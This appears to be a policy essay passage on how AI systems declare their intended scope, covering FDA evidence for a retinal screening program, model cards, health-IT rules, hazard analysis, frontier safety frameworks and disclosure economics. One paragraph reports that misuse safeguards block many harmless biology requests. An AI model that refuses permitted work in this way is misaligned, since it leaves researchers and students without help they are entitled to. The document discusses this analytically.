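Few AI devices have as much public evidence behind them as IDx-DR. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). Of these studies, 193 were retrospective and 53 were prospective (12 of them randomised). The records didn't give the design of the other 259. Only 29% of the 505 studies had data for each sex, and 23% for different age groups.

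A retrospective study runs the software on images that hospitals have already collected. It is quick and cheap and can include many rare cases. But whoever chooses the images may leave out blurred ones or those from an unusual scanner. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in the clinics, while a nearly identical version had 97% on a laboratory collection. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the trial's tougher standard, because its experts could see more of the retina than the program could. They also mention the poorer photographs taken by newly trained staff and the less selective choice of patients.

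*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices from 1995 to 2023. Only 31 summaries (4.5%) gave demographic characteristics such as the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities. Of the studies whose summaries stated how the data were collected, 83% were retrospective. Only 127 summaries reported the number of study sites, with a median of four, and 323 reported a sample size, with a median of 300 patients.

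An indication for "adults" covers everyone from students to people in nursing homes, and a buyer usually can't tell from these summaries how many of each the company tested. The studies show only that the public evidence is thin. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more, since companies submit confidential data that the summaries leave out.

The 510(k) route can make the problem worse. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) argues that weak evidence can pass along a chain of predicates, with each device relying on its resemblance to the one before. The retinal programs started with better evidence than most because the first device in their chain had a prospective trial. Its special controls also require later companies to provide their own clinical data.

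Recalls offer a rough check on whether missing studies matter. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the same 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

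Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but much of this difference may reflect the kinds of device involved. Products that combined software with hardware had a far higher recall rate than software alone, and a pump or scanner can break for reasons unrelated to its AI. Ren and colleagues used a model that accounted for such differences to estimate the one-year recall risk for a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems. Their estimate was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

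Problems with how people used the device were a stronger warning sign. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. These problems include use that the manufacturer didn't expect, so some recalls may have begun with use outside the declared scope. However, recall figures can't show how often accuracy falls, because a company recalls a device only after somebody notices a problem.

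### Why performance can fall within the indications

Even an accurate program can give less trustworthy results in a new clinic simply because fewer people there have the disease. The chance that a positive result is correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients with the disease, p:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

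In the IDx-DR trial, 73% of positive results were correct. But partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Of the 500 analysed participants who joined without this targeting, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. With a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 90.7%, 69% of positive results would be correct in a group like that. The figure would be 51% in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease and 33% where 5% do, even though all of these uses are within the program's indications.

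A false alarm for retinopathy leads to a visit to an eye specialist, which many patients with diabetes should be making anyway, while a false alarm for cancer could lead to a biopsy.

Sensitivity can also change with the mix of patients. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease (97%), but only 136 of the other 160 cases (85%). Sensitivity would therefore be somewhat lower in a clinic with mostly early disease than it was in the trial. The researchers couldn't fully analyse 29% of the participants whose lenses were cloudy or impossible to grade, compared with 5% of everyone else. Because cataracts are more common with age, a clinic with older patients would probably have more patients without a result.

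Changes in equipment can affect the image. Windecker and colleagues warn that accuracy may shift when a hospital replaces a scanner or even just updates it. The accuracy of the chest X-ray classifiers described earlier similarly varied with a balance of detail and shading that no doctor would notice.

The best test is an external validation, in which researchers try a system on patients, sites or equipment not used to develop it. Digital Diagnostics' handheld-camera trial comes close to this. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites and tested a version of the program that the company had adapted to Baxter's camera. This camera photographs a smaller area of the retina than the Topcon, and with less contrast.

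| | Topcon NW400, 2017 trial | Handheld camera |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 819 | 567 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.5% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 82.2% |

An indication worded only as "a retinal camera" would have covered both. The program also missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, mainly because the damage lay outside the photograph, where no improvement to the software could detect it.

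The software and the patients changed along with the camera, so the comparison doesn't isolate the camera's effect. Close to half the participants in the second trial were Hispanic, for example, compared with 16% in the first. People from Digital Diagnostics and Baxter also took part in the study, so it wasn't independent. But there is good evidence that the camera was largely responsible. When the Wisconsin experts graded the same handheld photographs, they detected disease in 67.2% of affected eyes, while the program detected it in 79.6%.

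Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the cheaper handheld camera could still do more good overall. Clinics would find more disease in total if it let them screen at least 7% more patients, since 87.2 divided by 81.5 is about 1.07. That is a reasonable argument for authorising it, provided that the indications and published accuracy figures distinguish it from the tabletop camera.

### Testing locally and monitoring afterwards

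Companies and many researchers reply that no trial can include every hospital, so each hospital should test a program on its own patients and keep monitoring it. Windecker and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for AI devices in particular, since patients and equipment change over time. Local testing and monitoring would catch some of the problems above and needn't delay a useful product, but the number of patients involved makes them difficult.

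Suppose a clinic wants to estimate the sensitivity of a retinal program to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. If the true sensitivity is about 87%, the clinic needs roughly 174 patients with the disease. If 19.4% of its patients have the disease, it has to give about 900 people a full expert examination, as many as IDx enrolled in the original trial. A large hospital network could pool patients from its sites, but the average might then hide poor results at one clinic with a badly adjusted camera.

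Routine care doesn't supply the missing information either. Specialists examine the patients whom the program flags, so they soon discover false alarms. Patients with a negative result go home for a year, and nobody learns which of them had the disease. A clinic could send a random sample of them to a specialist. About three in every 100 negative results would be wrong at the trial's accuracy, compared with about six if sensitivity had fallen to 75%. A sample of 100 could easily be too small to distinguish these rates, so the clinic would need several hundred patients.

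A clinic can track some warning signs without expert examinations, such as how often the program rejects photographs and how often it reports disease. A sudden jump in rejected photographs probably comes from a problem with the camera or the operator. A fall in positive results is harder to interpret because the patients may really be healthier.

Reporting harm to the regulator is a poor substitute for this kind of monitoring. If clinics screened 10,000 people like those the trial recruited without targeting, IDx-DR would miss about 245 cases. Yet FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists only one adverse-event report for this type of retinal screening software, a 2025 report that mentions glaucoma and raised eye pressure. Doctors have little reason to report a missed case as a malfunction when the label already states that the program will miss some.

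The EU requires device manufacturers to collect and review data on their products after sale, usually including clinical follow-up. In the United States, a 510(k) clearance doesn't normally require the company to keep measuring accuracy at its customers' sites. A hospital that wants those measurements can ask for them in the purchase contract, ideally with separate figures for each site and camera.

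## Declaring the scope of a general-purpose model

A retinal screening program does one job, so its developer can specify the disease it detects, the patients it is for and the camera it works with. A single language model can summarise a contract, debug a website or draft a letter to a patient's family doctor, and its developer may learn of a use only after customers have adopted it. Developers still publish scope declarations for such models, mostly in model cards.

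### What a model card contains

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model. At the time, a company adopting a model had little way of knowing where it would fail. For example, commercial face-analysis systems were already in use when people discovered that they made more errors on darker-skinned women.

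The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The declared scope is in the second section, which has three fields:

- **Primary intended uses** are the tasks the developer had in mind, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest.
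- **Primary intended users** might be hobbyists or businesses, which gives a hint of how well the model copes with unusual inputs.
- **Out-of-scope uses** are contexts in which people might be tempted to try the model, or other technology they might confuse it with. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", a token being a word or part of one.

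The card's later sections are supposed to follow from these fields. Under "factors", the developer lists the groups of people, instruments and environments that could affect performance in the intended use, and reports results for each. A card for the Pacific Northwest plant model might give its accuracy by type of camera and by season. A reader could compare the declaration with the tests, much as a reviewer compares a medical device's indications with its trial.

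Mitchell and colleagues let developers define a model's intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like. That did little harm in their two worked examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, because each model had a single task. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3, a language model that anyone could download, declared "commercial and research use in English". It put three things out of scope: unlawful use, anything that Meta's licence or usage policy prohibited, and other languages. Only the last of these helps a customer predict where the model may work badly.

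### What audits of the cards found

The largest early audit, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently but often left out evaluation and limitations, which a customer would need to judge whether a model suited a particular use. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately. Developers may therefore benefit from writing cards, although more downloads don't show that users chose more suitable models.

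That audit predates today's models, and most of the cards it covered came from individuals and small teams. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores large developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. An average of 40 shows that large developers were still leaving out a great deal, but the fall doesn't mean that every company had become more secretive, because the team had added harder indicators and new companies.

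Agents, which are models connected to tools such as a browser or an email account, had even less documentation. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in early 2026, covered 30 agents. Only four had their own safety document, and 25 of the entries contained no results from internal safety tests. A model card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because it might report how often the model misreads a document but not how often an agent built on it sends the document to the wrong person.

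These indexes mainly measure disclosure. A developer can earn credit for publishing a list of intended uses even if the list amounts to "anything lawful", and a high score doesn't mean anyone has tested the model for those uses.

### The card's standing in law

In most places the law doesn't require a developer to publish a model card, and usually nobody outside the company has verified the card's claims. A card can still have legal effects. A false claim may count as deceptive advertising, and under the AI Act a provider's statements help determine whether its system is high-risk.

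Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document the model's intended tasks, the kinds of systems it can be built into, and its acceptable use policy. Providers must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request and a version of it to companies that build products on the model, but they don't have to publish either. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

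A company building a product can rely on this when it chooses a model. But a provider could probably meet the duty to describe the tasks with a list like "writing, translation, analysis and coding". The provider doesn't have to show how well the model performs each task, the way a manufacturer must for a car's ODD.

### The American rule on health software

The United States government has just abolished a more specific duty for one kind of software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

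From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users, covering who built and paid for the tool, its training data, its validation and its known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists "Intended Use" and "Out of Scope Use" among the required fields. The software had to offer a plain-language description, on the screen or through a link. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), the duty applied when the developer supplied the tool as part of its certified product. A hospital that bought a tool elsewhere might therefore get no such description.

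ONC then proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and to drop what it called the "model card" requirements from another. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*) but still drops the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists these as displaying source attributes, keeping them up to date and managing the tool's risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

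Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness at the proposal stage.

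A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. If clinicians don't read the cards at the bedside, ONC had good reason to stop requiring software companies to build a screen for them. It had much less reason to stop requiring companies to write down what the tool is for, and it could have kept that requirement alone. ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, because many decision-support tools aren't regulated as devices.

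From the end of December, a hospital that wants to know a tool's intended and excluded uses will have to ask for this information in its purchase contract. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital.

The rule made developers disclose facts about their tools, but it did not set a minimum accuracy. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the rule's removal with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This became known because the government kept records of how the tool performed and a campaign group sued to obtain them. An intended-use field would not have revealed it.

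### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf claims that the risks of a general model are intractable without a declared scope, which goes further than calling for better cards. She made the claim in March 2023 and posted the paper again as a preprint in 2026. She starts by distinguishing requirements from safety measures. A requirement describes what the system should do. Safety, in the engineering sense, concerns the harm a system can do to people and things around it, and a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers intended. Khlaaf argues that AI developers blur the two when they treat a model that follows human intentions as safe.

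To assess safety in her sense, an engineer has to list hazards and estimate how severe and how likely each one is, all of which depends on where people use the system. An invented fact in a birthday poem is a nuisance, but in a prescription it could kill someone. If the application is "anything", the list of hazards has no end, and an invented fact has no single severity or likelihood.

She therefore proposes an operational design domain for AI systems, with five categories:

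1. **Application or domain**, such as health, law or finance, each with its own risk assessment.
2. **Users and agents**, including people who operate the system, people it makes decisions about, and any human who is supposed to check it.
3. **Vector**, the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the model, the interface or the arrangements for maintenance.
4. **Protected characteristics**, such as age, disability, language and race.
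5. **Assets**, including data, money, equipment and staff.

The assessors go through the combinations of these categories and record the hazards they find. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings form a risk index, such as 1C, which the team uses to decide what to fix first. They recalculate the index after each fix and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

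### A model that drafts discharge letters

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters. When a patient goes home, the model reads the notes from the stay and writes a letter to the patient's family doctor. A hospital doctor checks the letter and signs it. Khlaaf's categories might produce this declaration:

| Category | Declared for the letter-drafting model | A hazard it brings to mind |
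|---|---|---|
| Application | Letters in English for adults leaving general medical wards after 1 to 30 days | Staff use it for a newborn, whose doses depend on weight |
| Users and agents | A doctor who treated the patient reads the notes and signs | A doctor who never met the patient signs at the end of a shift |
| Vector | Typed notes, test results and the current medicines list | The list still shows a drug that a doctor stopped in a typed note |
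| Protected characteristics | Adults of any age, sex, ethnicity or disability | Notes taken through an interpreter are shorter, and the letter omits a symptom |
| Assets | Patient records and doctors' time | The letter includes details from another patient's record |

This is much more useful than "commercial and research use in English" because a tester now knows which wards to collect notes from and who has to take part. The exercise also identifies harms that occur when the model follows instructions. If the hospital asks for one-page letters, the model may comply by leaving out a recommendation to rescan a spot on the lung in six months.

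If the stopped drug in the third row is a blood thinner and the letter lists it as current, the family doctor may go on prescribing it, and the patient could bleed to death. The severity is therefore 1. If the hospital sends 50,000 letters a year and 10% of them concern a patient whose medicine was stopped in this way, 5,000 letters carry this risk. If the model gets 2% of those wrong and doctors catch four in five of the mistakes, the frequency is 20 wrong letters sent each year.

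In an example, Khlaaf puts the "occasional" band, C, between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Twenty wrong letters out of 50,000 is one in 2,500, which is below the band, but 20 out of the 5,000 letters in which the mistake was possible is one in 250, which is inside it. The hazard is therefore 1D if the hospital counts all letters and 1C if it counts only those in which the mistake was possible. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihood to future work, so an assessor using her template would first have to decide which letters to count.

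### Testing one application

The best evidence for Khlaaf's approach is that it makes the hospital's testing much easier. The hospital can draw a random sample of real notes from its archive of past stays, including as many cases of stopped medicines as it needs. It can also check the drafts against a standard, because a pharmacist can work out from the full record which medicines the patient was taking. As in the driving tests, 299 correct results in a row would show with 95% confidence that the error rate in cases of stopped medicines is below 1%.

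Nobody has a list of everything people will ask a general assistant, so a developer can't draw a fair sample of requests to test. The developer can sample last month's conversations if privacy rules allow, but next month's users may want something else. There is also no standard for judging all the answers, since experts may disagree on what a good answer to many of the questions would be.

The declaration also makes it possible to test the human check. Khlaaf distinguishes several roles that a person "in the loop" may play, from correcting errors to taking the blame for them, and one of her categories is "warm body". The calculation above depended heavily on the assumption that doctors catch four mistakes in five, which the hospital could test by planting mistakes in practice letters. If tired doctors caught only two in five, 60 wrong letters would go out each year instead of 20.

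### Uses nobody declared

People buy a general-purpose model largely because they don't have to decide in advance what it is for. A doctor might use one to translate a letter into Polish for a patient's daughter, check a half-remembered drug interaction, and rewrite a rota. If each use needed its own hazard analysis, most of the small ones would never get one, and the doctor would either do without the model or, more likely, use it anyway.

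Khlaaf, drawing a comparison with aircraft, argues that assurance needn't start with every conceivable use. Her approach would let a hospital certify a model for writing discharge letters without also certifying it for planning the staff rota. This works if serious uses are few and easy to recognise, but less well if a serious use looks like a casual one, as a question about drug interactions can.

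Her own categories are also too coarse to mark the boundary. One of her 17 example application domains, "Human Health", would cover discharge letters, cancer diagnosis and an app that reminds people to drink water. She expects organisations to add finer divisions, but most of her categories are headings under which to look for hazards, whereas a car's operating domain consists of limits, such as rainfall below 2.5 millimetres an hour. "Race", for example, belongs in the hazard analysis of a skin-cancer classifier, but a hospital couldn't sensibly restrict the system's use by race. A team that completes her table will have a much better list of risks, but will still have to write the limits itself.

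Writing these conditions is hard because language has no agreed dimensions. Engineers can divide rain into bands and expect a car to behave in roughly the same way within each. The hospital could divide its notes by length, number of medicines and type of ward, but two sets of notes that match on all three may differ in the one phrase that matters. In American hospitals, "d/c" can mean either "discharge" or "discontinue", so even a careful reader could take "d/c warfarin 5 mg" to mean that the patient is going home with the drug or that a doctor has stopped it. There is no vocabulary like ISO 34503 to prompt the hospital to list ambiguous abbreviations as a condition.

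This objection weakens a certificate for the letters but doesn't make it worthless. A random sample from the archive will contain ambiguous abbreviations about as often as the wards use them, even if nobody listed them. The hospital can therefore estimate the average error rate for its own letters quite well, but it can't tell whether that rate will hold at another hospital that abbreviates differently.

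Certifying a general model for everything it can do seems intractable. But it still seems possible to establish something useful about such a model before someone names an application, because the application hardly matters for some dangers.

### Regulating by capability

A person who wants help with a biological weapon will ignore the out-of-scope uses listed on a model card. For harms of this kind, several developers and legislatures now consider what a model could help someone do rather than what it is for.

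A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. The company names a few dangerous capabilities, such as giving a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, or finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended computer systems. It tests each new model for them. If a model reaches a capability threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company should strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft under the framework.

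This is an attempt to learn about r_out, the term in the field-risk formula for risk outside the declared scope. If a model can't help with a weapon even when experts try hard to make it, the developer needn't worry much about how many users will ask.

Lawmakers need a way to decide which models to cover before anyone has tested them, and most use the amount of training computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds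 $500 million. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

Training computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it once covered. Tests can also miss capabilities, because a model that fails a test may still have the capability, and a more skilful tester or better tools may later reveal it.

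The greater limitation for most users is that capability rules don't cover mistakes in ordinary use. A model could pass every test for weapons and hacking and still write a discharge letter that wrongly tells a family doctor to continue the blood thinner. Neither a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations nor a biology test would detect that mistake. Capability rules suit harms that are severe, depend on what the model can do and arise in much the same way wherever it is used. Mistakes in discharge letters depend on the ward, the notes and the doctor who signs, so they call for something like Khlaaf's method.

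California's law requires the developer of a new frontier model to publish a report before release that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. This makes the intended-use section of a model card mandatory for the largest models, though the developer still decides how broadly to write it.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026. They are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

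Anthropic had introduced the arrangement in June with version 5, releasing Mythos, which lacked some of Fable's restrictions, only to a small group of partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive to release publicly with any existing safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. The public therefore gained access to this class of model because Anthropic had come to trust its safeguards, not because the models had become less capable.

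A capability test of the underlying model gives the same result for both products. The two scopes differ in which requests the safeguards block and in who may log in. To assess Fable, a certifier would have to test the model together with its safeguards, since the model alone can do things that Fable is not supposed to do. To assess Mythos, the certifier would also need to know how Anthropic chooses which organisations to admit.

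In the terms used for automated driving, Fable has a permissive scope, meaning that everything is allowed unless a rule or safeguard excludes it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers the model for "the hardest knowledge work and coding problems", with particular strength in coding, finance and the sciences. Anthropic has at least built the product to refuse excluded requests, rather than only listing the exclusions in a document.

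The boundary also excludes some legitimate work. Anthropic said a change to Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduced false positives, or harmless requests that get blocked. Some false positives are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. About 99 of every 100 requests it blocks will be harmless. A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but a vaccine laboratory may be refused all day, which gives Anthropic a reason to offer the second product.

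For Mythos, Anthropic relies more on who the user is. A security company and an intruder may ask the same question about the same flaw, so knowing who is asking can help when the requests are worded identically. But approving an organisation is different from approving a use. Unless Anthropic ties access to a particular project, a laboratory approved for vaccine work could also use Mythos for something nobody had assessed, such as drafting its patients' discharge letters.

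## Why developers draw the scope narrowly, broadly or vaguely

Most developers can choose how to describe what they sell, as Anthropic did when it turned one model into two products. Developers also know their systems better than anyone who reads the description. The wording that suits a developer best depends on the reader, because a regulator will ask for more evidence if the scope is broad, while a customer may go elsewhere if it is narrow.

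### What the developer gains

A narrow scope reduces the testing a developer has to do. A robotaxi company that excludes heavy rain doesn't have to show that its cars are safe in it. A narrow scope can also reduce liability, since the company can argue that a customer who used the system outside its scope is responsible for the result. Sometimes a narrow scope avoids a set of rules altogether, as Tesla's Level 2 label does with California's driverless permits.

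*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) identifies a further incentive to declare a narrow purpose under the EU's AI Act. Because Article 25 can pass the provider's duties to a customer who changes a system's purpose, the provider gains by being "myopic" about what customers might do. A narrower purpose leaves the provider less to test and makes it easier for a customer's own idea to count as a change of purpose. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

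Moving duties to customers may also make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can reduce safety, while well-chosen standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. This mathematical result shows that the problem can arise, but not how often it does.

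A broad scope brings in more customers. A retinal program approved for any camera would appeal to clinics that already own one, whereas a program approved for a single model may require them to buy another.

Vague wording is useful to developers because it's hard to prove false. A company that promises driving in "good weather" can tell a customer that this includes drizzle, then tell an investigator after a crash that the drizzle was too heavy. But a company may also be vague because nobody has agreed on what the terms mean. *Setting AI in context* (2022) says that even SAE's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) leaves much room for interpretation.

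### Two carmakers with narrow scopes

Mercedes and BMW both sold Level 3 systems with a narrow scope and have since withdrawn them. While Mercedes's Drive Pilot was driving, the person behind the wheel could watch a film, and Mercedes took responsibility for any crash. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), the system worked only in daylight and good weather, at up to 64 km/h, on congested motorways that Mercedes had mapped in detail. German buyers paid between €5,000 and €9,000 for it.

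BMW charged €6,000 for a Level 3 system that worked on approved motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMWBLOG compares this with €1,450 for BMW's newer hands-off Level 2 system. In March 2026, BMW's head of research and development said there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that the company is still developing the technology.

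Mercedes offered a much broader scope once the driver was responsible for crashes. Its Level 2 system now helps with the whole trip, including city junctions and traffic lights. The broader scope fits the idea that liability makes companies cautious, but there is also a good engineering reason for it, since a supervising driver can handle situations that the system can't.

Regulation also partly explains why developers draw the scope narrowly. InsideEVs partly blames it for the limited abilities of Mercedes's Drive Pilot in the United States. Regulation can't be the whole explanation in Europe, because the UN regulation on automated lane keeping has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023, yet Mercedes raised its limit in Germany only to 95 km/h and BMW stayed at 60 km/h.

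### The same 140 harms

Suppose people use a product 100 million times a year. Of these uses, 80 million are in easy conditions, where it causes 0.5 harms per million uses, and 20 million are in hard conditions, where it causes 5 per million. The total is

$$80\times0.5+20\times5=40+100=140\ \text{harms}$$

The developer can declare both kinds of conditions or only the easy ones.

| Declaration | Certified harms per million uses | Actual uses | Actual harms |
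|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.4 | 100 million | 140 |
| Narrow, but people ignore it | 0.5 | 100 million | 140 |
| Narrow, and the product enforces it | 0.5 | 80 million | 40 |

The narrow declaration makes the product look almost three times as safe, but the product causes as much harm as before unless something stops people from using it in hard conditions.

This matters most when the certifier limits the harm rate. If it accepts at most 1 harm per million uses, the broad declaration fails. The developer could improve the product until the rate in hard conditions fell from 5 to 3 per million, which would lower the average to 1 and prevent 40 harms a year. It could instead remove the hard conditions from the declaration, which would cost almost nothing but prevent no harm.

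A developer can also pass by declaring a broader scope. Suppose it adds another 100 million easy uses at 0.5 harms per million. The product now causes 190 harms in 200 million uses, or 0.95 per million, and passes, even though it is just as dangerous in the hard conditions as before.

A certifier can prevent this by setting a limit for each condition, as the EU does for safety-relevant driving scenarios. But *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that developers can use randomisation to game requirements about the worst-performing group. For instance, a developer might switch at random between two versions with different weaknesses, so that the average for each condition looks acceptable.

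Enforcing the narrow scope, as the Stay in Your Lane bill in the US Congress would require for driving systems, reduces the total from 140 harms to 40. It also removes 20 million uses, some of which people presumably valued. Whether the public is safer depends on what people do instead. The total falls only if the alternative causes fewer than 5 harms per million uses. If it causes 8 per million, the total rises to 200. A certifier should therefore ask about the alternative before demanding a restriction, particularly in medicine, where a patient the program can't screen may get no examination.

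### When a seller has to be honest

Economists have long studied sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. Their main finding is that a seller may have to reveal the truth if buyers can check its claims.

Suppose each robotaxi company's cars can handle some maximum rainfall between 0 and 10 mm/h, with every value equally likely. Cities pay more for cars that can handle heavier rain. A company can publish a test result that proves its cars' maximum or say nothing, but it can't fake the result.

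If no company published its rain limit, cities would assume the average, 5 mm/h. A company whose cars can handle 8 mm/h would do better by publishing, and so would every other company above 5. Cities would then infer that the silent companies were all below 5 and assume an average of 2.5. Companies above 2.5 would now publish, the assumed average would fall to 1.25, and so on. Eventually, only a company whose cars can't handle any rain would have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) developed the argument, as did work Paul Milgrom published the same year.

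Vague claims fail in the same way. If a company proves only that its cars can handle at least 3 mm/h, a sceptical city will assume the limit is exactly 3, because a company that could prove 4 would have done so.

The argument only works if buyers are very suspicious of silence, and people often aren't. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) notes that earlier research found people too trusting about what a seller left out. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes experiments in which people often withheld bad news about a single attribute and their audience remained too optimistic. A driving system's scope may have dozens of attributes, so a reader could easily fail to notice that one is missing.

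### When nobody can check the claim

If the companies can claim any rainfall figure without proof, and always want cities to believe the highest one, they will all claim 10 mm/h and cities will learn nothing from the claims. Economists call claims that are free to make and can't be verified "cheap talk".

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the interests of a seller and a buyer partly agree, the seller will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth. In the rain example, suppose a company wants cities to overestimate its limit by 1 mm/h but no more, because a larger exaggeration would lead to crashes and complaints. It could use two phrases, "light rain" for limits from 0 to t and "heavy rain" for limits from t to 10. A city would then assume that the limit is in the middle of the range, at t/2 if it hears "light rain" and (t + 10)/2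 if it hears "heavy rain".

A company whose true limit is exactly t must have no reason to prefer either phrase. The figure it wants the city to believe, t + 1, must therefore lie halfway between the two assumptions:

$$t+1=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2}+\frac{t+10}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=3$$

"Light rain" therefore means anything up to 3 mm/h, and "heavy rain" means anything from 3 to 10. Cities couldn't trust a third phrase, because some companies would always gain by choosing the wrong one. If companies wanted to exaggerate by 2.5 mm/h or more, even two phrases would give cities no information. Forcing these companies to give a precise figure wouldn't help unless somebody could check it.

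Real declarations range from easily checked facts to something close to cheap talk.

| Declaration | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The retinal program works with the Topcon NW400 | Yes, by looking at the camera |
| The car won't drive itself in rain of 2.5 mm/h or more | Yes, with sprinklers or weather records |
| The program detects 87% of cases in adults with diabetes | Yes, but it takes a large trial |
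| The robot can operate in "light to moderate fog" | Only after agreeing on what "moderate" means |
| The chatbot isn't intended for hiring | Partly, since advertising can contradict it |
| The model is for "commercial and research use" | Hardly, since almost any use fits |

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that claims range from perfectly verifiable ones to ones a speaker can falsify without penalty. A model card is closer to the second kind, but a developer can still be sued for deceptive advertising over a false one.

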